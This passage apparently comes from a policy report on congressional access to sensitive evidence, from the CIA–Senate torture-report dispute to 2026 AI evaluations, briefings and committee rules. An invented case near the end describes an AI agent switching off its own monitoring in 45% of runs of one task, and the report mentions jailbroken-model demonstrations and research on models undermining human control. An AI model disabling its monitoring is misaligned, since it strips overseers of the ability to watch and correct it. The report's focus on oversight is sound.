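The staff removed the sensitive names and locations themselves instead of submitting the pages to the CIA's reviewers. Feinstein argued that this was lawful and kept to the spirit of the agreement. She had good reason to fear that the remaining drafts would disappear too, but her staff had still bypassed a procedure the committee had accepted. As long as the CIA ran the system, the committee could protect the evidence only by removing a copy from it.

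#### The search of the committee's files

In late 2013 Feinstein asked for the complete review, and in January 2014 the CIA refused. Some of its employees suspected that the committee already had parts of it. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) describes what they did next:

1. On 9 January, CIA employees used administrator access to look for the summaries on the drive of the committee's majority staff. They did not ask the committee first.
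2. Between 9 and 12 January, a CIA lawyer had three computer specialists enter the drive on three occasions.
3. Two CIA lawyers also asked a monitoring team to examine the Senate staff's activity. They told the team that the director, John Brennan, had ordered this, but the inspector general found no evidence that he had, or that he knew about it at the time.
4. Brennan learned of the monitoring team's work on 14 January and ordered it to stop. He told Feinstein and the vice chairman, Saxby Chambliss, about the search the next day.
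5. The CIA's security office investigated anyway, and reconstructed some of the Senate staff's emails.
6. On 7 February the CIA's acting general counsel reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes.

Feinstein made the dispute public in March, calling the report to the Justice Department a potential attempt to intimidate her staff. On 31 July the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) largely supported her complaint about the search. It found that two lawyers and three computer specialists had improperly entered the committee's drive or caused others to do so. The accusation against the Senate staff had no sound factual basis, because its author had relied on inaccurate information. The computer specialists also showed "a lack of candor" in interviews.

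The inspector general did not examine the Senate staff's conduct, so the findings did not settle whether the staff should have had the Panetta review. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side.

Brennan apologized to Feinstein and Chambliss, according to an Associated Press report published by PBS. He also appointed an accountability board, which reached a different conclusion from the inspector general's. The Verge reported that the board found the five employees had "acted reasonably to investigate a potential security breach" and stressed that the network had no clear rules.

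The board had some basis for that. The two sides had never signed a formal memorandum about access to the network, and a notice warned Senate staff at every login that they had no expectation of privacy. A Senate aide told the Associated Press, in another report published by PBS, that the CIA's right to monitor its own network was one reason nobody faced charges. But the 2009 letters specified who could enter the committee's drive, and the inspector general concluded that the CIA had broken the common understanding they set out. That seems the fairer reading, because an automatic login notice is weak evidence that the Senate had agreed to let the agency read its files.

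### Who controls a report once agencies have copies

The committee published a 500-page summary of its study on 9 December 2014 (Feinstein 2014, *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*). The full classified version ran to about 6,700 pages. Feinstein sent copies to the president and several agencies, and encouraged officials to use it to avoid repeating the program's mistakes. The executive branch now held a document that Congress had written, which reversed the usual arrangement.

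The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, sued to obtain the full report under the Freedom of Information Act. The act gives the public a right to request records from agencies, but not from Congress, so the case, *ACLU v. CIA*, depended on whether the copies the agencies held were agency records or still belonged to the committee.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the ACLU on 13 May 2016. The court based its decision on whether Congress had shown a clear intention to keep control of the document, not on who physically held it. It found that intention in a letter the committee had sent the CIA in June 2009. Under the letter, the committee's notes, drafts and final reports would remain congressional records, even after the investigation ended, and the committee alone would control them.

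The ACLU argued that Feinstein had given up this control when she sent the report out and encouraged officials to use it. The court disagreed, finding that letting agencies use the report internally was consistent with keeping control of it, and that her covering letter did not clearly withdraw the 2009 terms. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The decision concerned public access under one statute. It did not settle who would win a dispute between a committee and a president over the same document, or give Congress control over records that an agency had written and lent to it. It is useful to committees because it shows that written terms can still apply after a document changes hands, if a committee sets them early enough. The same terms also kept secret a report on government abuses that the ACLU had sought, because the committee that wrote it still controlled it.

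Formal control did not guarantee that the copies were safe. In the month of the ruling, TheBlaze's *CIA Inspector General's Office Admits to 'Mistakenly' Destroying Its Only Copy* (2016) reported that the CIA's internal watchdog had destroyed its copy by mistake. Richard Burr, the Republican who succeeded Feinstein as chairman, had asked the executive branch in January 2015 to return all the copies. The Obama administration did not return them, and placed one among the president's official records, where Burr could not easily recall it. Several agencies returned theirs in 2017, under President Trump.

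## What AI evidence legislators were shown in 2026

AI evidence reached Congress in 2026 mostly through talk and demonstrations, rather than in documents like those the CIA and the Senate committee had argued over. Companies briefed legislators and their staff, and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) told two senators about a powerful model. News accounts of these sessions do not mention any document that a committee kept.

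### Briefings for the House Homeland Security Committee

In spring 2026, two American AI companies limited access to new models with strong hacking skills. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release because the model could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers.

On 23 April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The sessions covered the implications of the companies' advanced cyber models for infrastructure such as power and water. They also covered a White House memo accusing China of copying American AI models. OpenAI said it had held several briefings with House and Senate committees that week.

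Companies have no authority to classify information, so the classified parts of these briefings presumably came from the government or from work the companies had done for it. Axios did not report why the sessions were classified or whether the companies left any documents behind.

Committee members attended another session that week on jailbroken models, meaning models manipulated into ignoring their safeguards. The presenters showed how such models could help someone carry out a school shooting or bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told reporters afterwards that it was "very scary". Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, was struck that most of what he had seen was easy to obtain. If he was right, custody mattered little in this case, because other legislators could have asked an expert to repeat the demonstration.

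They could not do that with Anthropic's Mythos model. On 13 May the company's staff demonstrated it live to committee members in a session closed to the public but apparently unclassified. An aide who attended told reporters that members saw how the model could "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities". According to GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, the aide described the session as one of the first live demonstrations for Congress. Members also asked about safeguards, Chinese access to advanced chips and which federal agencies could use the model.

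A live demonstration can be more convincing than a written claim because people see the model do the work. But Anthropic supplied the model and probably chose the task, and one successful run does not show how often the model fails, how much help it needs or whether a competitor's model could do the same. In June more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were arguing against government restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down any advantage over other models. Members who had watched only Anthropic's demonstration could not have judged whether the experts' claim was true.

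The aide concluded that federal agencies needed access to the most advanced American models. That may be correct, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Defense Department over being labeled a "supply chain risk".

CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* names three members who missed the demonstration: Bennie Thompson, the committee's top Democrat; Ogles, who chairs its cybersecurity subcommittee; and Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's top Democrat. Ramirez's office expected her to get a summary from staff. The absent members could have read a document later, but only Anthropic could repeat the demonstration. If the demonstration left no test results, logs or recording, the committee's only record is what the people in the room wrote down or remember.

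Committee Democrats were also asking Anthropic for a classified briefing. An unclassified session could cover the model's general abilities, but probably not what it had found in the government's systems.

### Warner's remark about classified systems

By mid-May, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, had also been briefed on Mythos by General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner told Politico about the briefing but gave no details.

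On 11 June Warner said publicly that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, and he attributed the claim to Rudd. He was speaking at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reports that he was arguing for mandatory testing of the most advanced models before release.

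On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more limited account:

| | Warner's remark | The official's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Broke into systems | Identified certain vulnerabilities |
| How many systems | "Almost all" classified systems | No number or share |
| How long it took | Hours | Hours to find the vulnerabilities, with no time given for exploiting them |
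| The setting | Not explained in the quoted remark | A test that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies |
| Who vouched for it | Rudd, as Warner recalled | An official who would not be named |

The official confirmed that Mythos had found vulnerabilities within hours, but cautioned that this did not mean it had exploited them in that time. A vulnerability is a flaw that might let an attacker in. Exploiting it means using it to get in, which other defenses may still prevent.

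The official did not rule out that the model got into some systems later, and the article does not address whether "almost all" was accurate, so Warner may have been closer to the truth than the correction suggests. The Next Web noted that agencies were probing their own defenses in an exercise, and that nobody was claiming an outsider had broken in.

The difference could have arisen at several points. Rudd may have used the words "broke into" himself, or Warner may have shortened a longer explanation. The official may also have wanted to make an embarrassing result sound milder. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without a public document, and both the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

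The dispute resembles the one over the 2002 interrogation briefings. In both, the public had to choose between a legislator's recollection and an official's. But Warner was better placed than most senators to get the details right, because his committee's staff includes experts with security clearances. It is unclear from the news accounts whether any of them joined him or whether he saw written results.

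Neither the Associated Press nor The Next Web reported any accusation that Warner had broken secrecy rules. The problem was accuracy, and a few unclassified lines from the NSA could have prevented much of the confusion by explaining whether the model got into any system and how much people helped it. Those details also matter to Warner's argument, because a model that finds flaws in hours is a good reason to test models before release, but one that can get into most classified networks by itself might justify much stricter measures.

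### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

In December the public learned of a more sensitive discovery about cryptography, the mathematics that secures bank transactions, messages and software updates. The companies had taken the discovery to the executive branch first.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

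The companies and the administration had been talking privately since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works with AI companies, that progress on the relevant mathematics was unexpectedly fast. The administration then asked the companies to pause. All three did, according to anonymous sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

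The first official warning came on 2 December, when the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA also urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to switch to the newer standards faster (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

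Some people outside the US government had also received briefings. The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, wrote online that his company had been briefed, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026).

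| Who learned of the weaknesses | When | How the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | From about summer 2026 | VandeHei |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | By early December | Its chief technical officer |
| Cloudflare | By early December | Its chief executive |
| The House and Senate intelligence committees | Unknown | No public account found |

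As of 7 December, there appears to be no public record of whether or when anyone told the intelligence committees. Neither the companies' joint statement nor VandeHei's article mentions Congress. This omission is weak evidence that the committees did not know, because officials normally keep such briefings secret. The public learned that Rudd had briefed Warner and Cotton on Mythos only because Warner mentioned it to a reporter.

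It is also unclear whether the law required anyone to tell them. The National Security Act requires the president to keep the committees informed of the government's intelligence activities, and a company's mathematical research is not obviously one. The duty would apply more clearly if the NSA used the weaknesses to read foreign communications. Even then, the agency might brief only the top two members of each committee.

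#### What a committee could ask the NSA

Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and cybersecurity researcher, asked whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, a question the committees are unusually well placed to ask. The agency breaks codes as well as protecting government networks, so it can have a reason to keep a flaw secret and use it. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose flaws it finds. Soghoian believes this process favors secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He argued that people outside the intelligence agencies should help make such decisions.

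He presented no evidence that the NSA had known, and the British agency described the discovery as new, which is slight evidence that the NSA had not. Only people with access to classified information can settle the question. An intelligence committee could ask for the records, while most other legislators would have to rely on the committee's answer.

Legislators without a briefing had to rely on the same incomplete public information as everyone else. One software engineer inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common type of encryption. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. A legislator who repeated the word without that warning could have alarmed the public even if the source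 was right. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the government's advice.

### How a company's discovery could become classified

According to Geo News, the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let the agency see significant findings first. The agency has shared the proposals with AI companies, but Reuters could not establish whether the rules would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

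Under Executive Order 13526, officials can currently classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. A company's independent discovery may not qualify, but a government contract or a joint test could make it eligible. A mandatory first look might also do so, depending on how the rule defined control. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work.

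Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted that the government should decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research because the research is important to national security. Soghoian expected the NSA's effort to fail because foreign companies could do the same research. Both could be right, since a government may have good reasons to keep a discovery secret but be unable to stop others from making it.

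Legislators can now ask a company directly for evidence, and it can agree or refuse. If the findings were classified and the NSA held them, the intelligence committees could ask for them as part of their ordinary oversight. A representative outside the House committee would normally need that committee's approval, and the committee would first have to consult the Director of National Intelligence. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who holds that job, also chairs the administration's AI task force. The committee would then be consulting an official who was helping to manage the problem the representative wanted to examine.

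### Duties to report AI tests

The executive branch is collecting more AI evidence, largely through voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers choose whether to have their most advanced AI systems vetted for national security risks for up to a month before release. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". If his report is right, the agencies probably hold test results that explain why they stopped some models and allowed others.

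Congress does not automatically receive those results when an agency has them. A routine safety test of a commercial product may not count as an intelligence activity under the National Security Act, though a test that the NSA runs on classified networks is more likely to. The act does not require AI companies to report, but a company may brief a committee because it wants to or because it fears a subpoena.

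Congress can create more specific duties. It regularly uses the annual intelligence authorization bills to require reports from the agencies, so the bills for fiscal years 2026 and 2027 are the first places to look for a duty covering AI tests. The wording would matter because a requirement to report "significant" results, for example, would let the agency decide which results were significant.

Warner's proposal for mandatory testing would produce more evidence but would not by itself send it to legislators. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access to advanced models, CyberScoop reported. With early access, the agencies would have more to report, and his committee could request more from them.

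### Four kinds of AI evidence

Who holds AI evidence, and its legal status, vary by source:

| Kind of evidence | Usual holder | Legal status | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified government tests | The agency, sometimes with the company | Classified, under the originating agency's control | Mythos tests on classified systems |
| Company trade secrets | The company | Usually unclassified but commercially confidential | The companies' methods for finding cryptographic weaknesses, unless the government has since classified them |
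| Material from employees | The employee, and usually the company too | Depends on the contents and on any confidentiality agreement or whistleblower law | Possibly some of what anonymous sources told Reuters about the pause in cryptography research |
| Reports by outside evaluators | The evaluator, often with the company | Depends on the evaluator's agreement with the company, unless the report is public | The UK AI Security Institute's assessment of Mythos |

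One test can produce more than one kind of evidence. When Mythos examined classified systems, the list of flaws belonged in a secure room, but a general measure of the model's skill might not have. If an agency put all the results in one classified report, most legislators could have trouble obtaining the unclassified parts.

The law protects a company if a competitor steals its trade secrets, but the Speech or Debate Clause would probably protect a legislator who described them on the House floor. A company worried about this has to trust the committee's rules and the members' discretion. That may be one reason to demonstrate a model without leaving documents behind, although the news reports do not give Anthropic's reasons.

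Employees can reveal problems that their company would rather not show. The procedure that eventually took the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard to Congress is for people who work for the intelligence agencies or their contractors. An engineer worried about an unclassified safety test at an AI company may have no such route, and may risk a lawsuit by taking documents to a committee. Talking to a reporter anonymously may feel safer, but then legislators get a claim without the test results behind it.

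Evaluators outside both the company and the US intelligence agencies can check a company's claims. The Next Web reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Mythos substantially better at offensive hacking than any model it had tested before. This finding supports the claim that Mythos was unusually capable, but it does not settle whether Mythos broke into American classified systems. Congress would also find it difficult to compel a British agency to hand over unpublished results.

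Anthropic's separate research on the newer cryptographic standards was much easier to check. The company showed the results to the US government and outside cryptographers before publishing them on 30 November. According to Soghoian, the cryptographers found the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Any legislator could read the research and ask an independent expert about it, without applying to a committee or entering a secure room.

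## Which access rules would carry over to AI evidence

The committees need no new rules for AI evidence that is classified. A report on the flaws a model found in classified networks can be stored with other classified material, and members outside the committee can apply to read it in the same way. The harder case is evidence that a company owns and no agency has classified, such as internal test results or logs of what an AI agent did. The House committee's rules protect some of this evidence but do not set out who else may read it.

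### House Rule 10(F) and its gaps

Rule 10(F) of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence lets the chair apply the committee's secrecy rules to unclassified evidence. After consulting the ranking minority member, the chair can treat sensitive or confidential information as executive session material if the committee obtained it by subpoena or request and has not put it on the record at an open hearing. The committee can overrule the chair. Classified material obtained by subpoena automatically becomes executive session material.

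A developer could give the committee an unclassified report with some assurance of secrecy, but only if the chair agrees. Members and staff then may not disclose the information.

The rule does not mention evidence that arrives unrequested, such as from an employee, though the committee could then formally request the same documents. Executive session status also does not make the secrecy oath, the registry or the procedure for outside members apply, because these cover only classified information. The committee could therefore hold a company report that its members may not discuss, that is not listed in the registry and that other representatives have no clear way to request.

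Clause 2(e) of House Rule XI may help those representatives, because it gives every House member access to committee records. But the intelligence committee has its own provisions in House Rule X, so it could argue that the general rule does not apply to it.

Penalties for leaks would also be weaker. Laws against leaking classified information would not cover an unclassified safety test, nor would the nondisclosure agreement that House committee staff sign, which applies only to classified information. An aide who passed a developer's report to a competitor could still be fired for breaking the committee's rules, and the developer might be able to sue. A legislator who did the same would answer mainly to colleagues, as with classified documents.

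The Senate committee can protect unclassified evidence as "committee sensitive", but the rules in the Congressional Record let its members and staff share such material with executive branch officials without prior approval if the officials need it for government work. That could worry a company in a dispute with an agency, as Anthropic was with the Defense Department.

### Ten rules and how well they fit

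No committee appears to have publicly tested these rules on unclassified AI evidence, so the verdicts below are judgments based mainly on how the rules have worked for classified documents. "Carries over" means the procedure would work unchanged if a committee extended it to unclassified material.

| Rule | Verdict | Reason or main change |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded rooms and device bans | Carries over | Suitable for pages that could help an attacker or a competitor |
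| Full access for committee members | Carries over | Stops a chair from hiding a damaging test from colleagues |
| Access log | Carries over | Helps trace leaks, if Congress keeps it |
| Registry | Needs changing | Should list unclassified evidence from every source |
| Notes held by the committee | Needs changing | Readers need a right to see their notes again |
| Written request and record vote | Needs changing | The committee should have to vote to refuse access, not to grant it |
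| Notice to the originator | Needs changing | Could expose an employee who supplied the evidence |
| Requests to restrict access | Needs changing | Developers need a formal route with narrow grounds |
| Read-and-return | Fails | Nobody can analyze agent logs in one sitting |
| Release procedure | Fails | Depends on a president's objection to releasing government secrets |

### The rules that carry over

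Some unclassified AI evidence is dangerous enough that it should be read only in a guarded room. If an agent breaks into a test network, its log may contain instructions that would work on other networks, and a reader with a phone could photograph them. But most of a long evaluation report is unlikely to be that sensitive, and keeping all of it in a secure facility would make routine results harder to read without protecting much.

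Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing all its safety information. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. Those are reasonable tests for deciding which pages to keep in the guarded room, provided the committee applies them and not the company.

Full access for committee members also suits AI evidence. The Senate rule covers "all papers and other material received from any source", classified or not. The House wording is less clear, but probably covers unclassified material too. Only the executive branch can ask the House chair to restrict members' access, so a developer could not use that exception to keep a bad test result from the minority party.

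A log of who read what, and when, would help trace leaks of trade secrets as well as government secrets. The committee should keep the log from the developer, so that the developer can't track readers' searches as the Justice Department tracked Pramila Jayapal's. The log could also omit search terms and record only which files people open.

### Evidence that has to be searched or run

A legislator can read a 400-page report, but the logs of thousands of agent runs are too long to read from start to finish. Someone who knows what a failure looks like has to search and sort them.

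Outside evaluators have negotiated for this kind of access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which the nonprofit research lab can examine many transcripts of earlier training and test runs, read models' raw reasoning, and use some of its own tools.

A committee could copy the logs to a computer with no internet connection and hire an engineer to search them. The House committee could hire an engineer without a security clearance, but the Senate committee could not.

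The registry would need more detail than a title and number. Developers update their models, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. Each entry should record the version tested, the number of files received and anything the developer held back. Without that last detail, committee members might not realize they had received only the successful runs.

The House committee can subpoena electronic records and "any other tangible item", which clearly covers logs. This power may not cover the use of a live model running on a company's servers, so the committee would probably need the company's cooperation.

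A recorded demonstration is a reasonable substitute if the committee's own expert chooses some of the tasks. The committee should keep the instructions, the model version and all outputs, including those from failed attempts. House committee rules require a transcript or recording of testimony at hearings but not at briefings. The Mythos demonstration that CyberScoop reported in May was a closed briefing for a different House committee. The intelligence committee could get a better record by holding a closed hearing, though a transcript alone would not show what happened on the screen.

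### Requests and notes

A committee would have little reason to consult the Director of National Intelligence before each vote on an outside member's request to see a company's unclassified safety tests, unless the tests also involve intelligence work.

A better rule would grant access within a fixed period unless the committee voted to refuse. The House Armed Services Committee's presumption of access is a useful precedent, and a deadline would stop the committee from refusing by delay. The record vote would still help, because a member who wanted to keep a colleague out would have to vote that way publicly. For the few pages that could help an attacker, the committee could keep the current practice of voting before anyone outside the committee reads them.

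The committee should store readers' notes on restricted pages, but readers should have a right to consult those notes again. They could take their notes on the rest of a report out of the building. A legislator drafting a bill on AI testing needs the test results at hand, and locking up notes on unrestricted pages would not protect any restricted information.

### When an employee supplies the evidence

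The House committee must notify an agency when it shares the agency's documents, but this duty does not cover companies. Extending it to AI developers might seem fair, since they have an interest in who reads their trade secrets.

But if an employee supplied the document, the notice would reveal that the committee has it. Company systems often record who opened or downloaded a file, so even a title or date could identify the source. Under the House rules, a witness can ask the committee not to publish their name, but the chair may release it anyway, and the rule does not cover identifying details in a document.

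The committee should therefore give notice only for evidence that the developer supplied itself. However, a developer that doesn't know about a leaked report cannot explain that the report is out of date or incomplete. The committee could reduce this problem by requesting a broad set of documents that includes the leaked one. The developer could then explain the report without learning that someone had leaked it, although a very specific request might still expose the employee.

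### What developers agreed with outside evaluators

A rule on developers' requests to restrict access could build on existing terms. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with outside evaluators on what the evaluators could see and publish.

Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) quotes the main terms in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will study whether models try to undermine human control. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

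| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company laptops and tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks with a handful of models |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
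| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information, but in Apollo's case not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic cannot veto publication | Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they are justified | Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions |

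#### How redaction worked in practice

The terms for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) let Anthropic redact any non-public information, which was broader than the October announcement suggested. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were meant to keep back information that could help other AI developers move faster. The October terms may not have applied to this assessment, so the redactions don't prove that Anthropic broke them.

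METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence it could not discuss, so readers knew they were seeing those conclusions without most of their support. Redactions do not always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted beyond what it noted.

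A public version can also be accurate but less informative than the private one. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

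A legislator who read only the public sentence would not have known how close the estimate was. METR also read the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

#### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

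OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that the evaluators' access was too narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal chat messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with something damaging to report might reasonably stay silent.

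OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff. Mowshowitz welcomed the project because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the restrictions might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

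#### Which terms a committee could borrow

A committee could reasonably adopt Anthropic's narrow categories and Apollo's ban on redacting findings for being unfavorable. Developers would apply for each restriction in writing, and it would expire unless the committee renewed it. Any member should be able to appeal to the full committee, which the current House rule on executive branch requests does not allow.

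Congress should not accept OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal models. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, and legislators would want to know about a serious failure during that time. A developer also should not approve the committee's staff, as OpenAI approves the Transluce employees who work on its premises.

OpenAI also agreed that Transluce would give its complete, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A congressional committee could ask for the same copy. Anthropic said it made its November redactions to keep information from competitors. That is a good reason to store the pages securely but a weak reason to withhold them from Congress.

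### Read-and-return and the release procedure

Read-and-return fails mainly because a legislator may have only an hour with the material. Evaluators can work on a company's premises because they stay for weeks or months. Even they depend on the company for more access. Transluce can ask OpenAI for additional material, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. A committee that reads a developer's logs only on the developer's computers also cannot be sure that the same files will be there next time, as the Senate committee discovered at the CIA.

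Committees don't need custody of everything. The full model is extremely valuable to thieves, and storing it in Congress would create a large risk for little benefit. A supervised session on the company's system is a better way to examine the model, as long as the committee keeps its own record.

The procedure for releasing classified material does not suit AI evidence either, but for a different reason. It depends on the president's right to object, which does not apply to unclassified evidence from a company. The committee can publish such evidence by its own vote, and the developer has no formal right to be notified or to reply.

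That could be unfair to the developer, and dangerous to the public if the committee missed a page that explained how to carry out an attack. A replacement rule could give the developer a short period to request redactions on the agreed grounds, and the committee would then decide. The published version should state whether the redacted material affected the conclusions.

The House committee already has useful rules for the last step, issuing a report. It must approve an investigative or oversight report by majority vote, and members must have at least three days to read it first. Members who disagree can attach their own views. If the committee had to publish the report and those views together, the public would not have to wait weeks for a rebuttal, as it did with the memo on Carter Page.

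### An evaluation report from receipt to summary

In this invented case, the NSA wants to use a company's AI agent to maintain some of its unclassified networks. The House Intelligence Committee asks the company for its internal evaluation of the agent and receives a 400-page report with logs of 600 test runs.

According to the report, the agent switched off its own monitoring in 18 runs, or 3%. The logs show that all 18 involved the same type of task, which the agent attempted only 40 times. It therefore switched off monitoring in 45% of its attempts at the task most like the work the NSA has in mind.

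#### Under the existing rules

The chair uses Rule 10(F) to treat everything as executive session material. Committee members can probably read all of it, but the registry does not have to list the material because it is unclassified and did not come from the executive branch. Members might not learn of the report unless someone tells them. No rule requires the committee to give them a way to search the logs, so most read the summary and remember the 3% figure.

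A House Science Committee member drafting a bill on AI testing hears about the report from a journalist and asks to read it. The intelligence committee could answer that Rule 14 covers only classified information, and the member could cite the general House rule on access to committee records. They could argue for weeks about which rule applies.

If the committee eventually votes to share the report but not the logs, the representative also sees the 3% and cannot discover the 45%. The committee's secrecy rules still cover any notes, even those on harmless pages. Because the access log also covers only classified information, the committee may have no record of the visit.

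The majority then publishes a short summary that describes the failures as rare. A dissenting member who knows about the 45% figure can attach additional views, but would probably need the committee's permission to include it. The company has no right to see the summary before publication, and the committee doesn't have to mention what it left out.

#### Under adapted rules

The deadlines here are as invented as the case:

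1. **Receipt:** Staff enter the report and logs in the registry, with the model version and number of files. They send every House office an unclassified title.
2. **Restrictions:** The company has ten days to identify sensitive passages. The chair and ranking minority member agree to restrict 30 pages that describe how the agent disabled its monitoring. If they disagreed, the committee would decide.
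3. **Analysis:** An engineer on the committee's staff copies the logs to an offline computer, sorts the runs by task and finds the 45%.
4. **The outside request:** The representative asks for access and gets it within five working days, because no majority votes to refuse. The engineer explains the result, and the representative takes away notes on the 370 unrestricted pages.
5. **The log:** The committee records which files the representative opened and when. It does not give this record to the company.
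6. **The summary:** The company gets ten days to comment on a draft. The committee then votes to publish both failure rates and disclose that it withheld 30 pages. It states that those pages explain the method but do not change the rates.

These rules would take more staff time and would let more people read a company's confidential work. They also wouldn't guarantee that anyone sorted the logs by task. A good engineer could have found the same problem under the existing rules, if the chair had hired one and given them the logs. The main advantage of the adapted rules is that finding the problem would depend less on the chair.

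### Published proposals and the main objections

There appears to be no detailed public proposal for how legislators should read unpublished AI evidence. The closest is a preliminary METR paper on what companies should disclose about risks from advanced models. PulseAugur's automated summary of the paper, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, lists several levels of disclosure, including sharing with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. The summary does not mention reading rules for members of Congress.

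Developers could use two objections from the same summary. Disclosure could leak competitive information, and it could discourage companies from looking for risks.

The concern about leaks is legitimate, because a committee cannot undo the disclosure of a training method. Narrow restrictions and guarded rooms would reduce this risk but not remove it. The record of outside members with classified documents is only limited reassurance, because most of what they read would have been of little use to a business competitor.

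The second objection is harder to answer. A company that must hand over every bad result may choose to run fewer tests or write less down. Requiring certain tests would help, because the company could not avoid bad results by skipping those tests. The committee could also ask which other tests the company had decided not to run. Even so, employees might become more careful about what they put in writing, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

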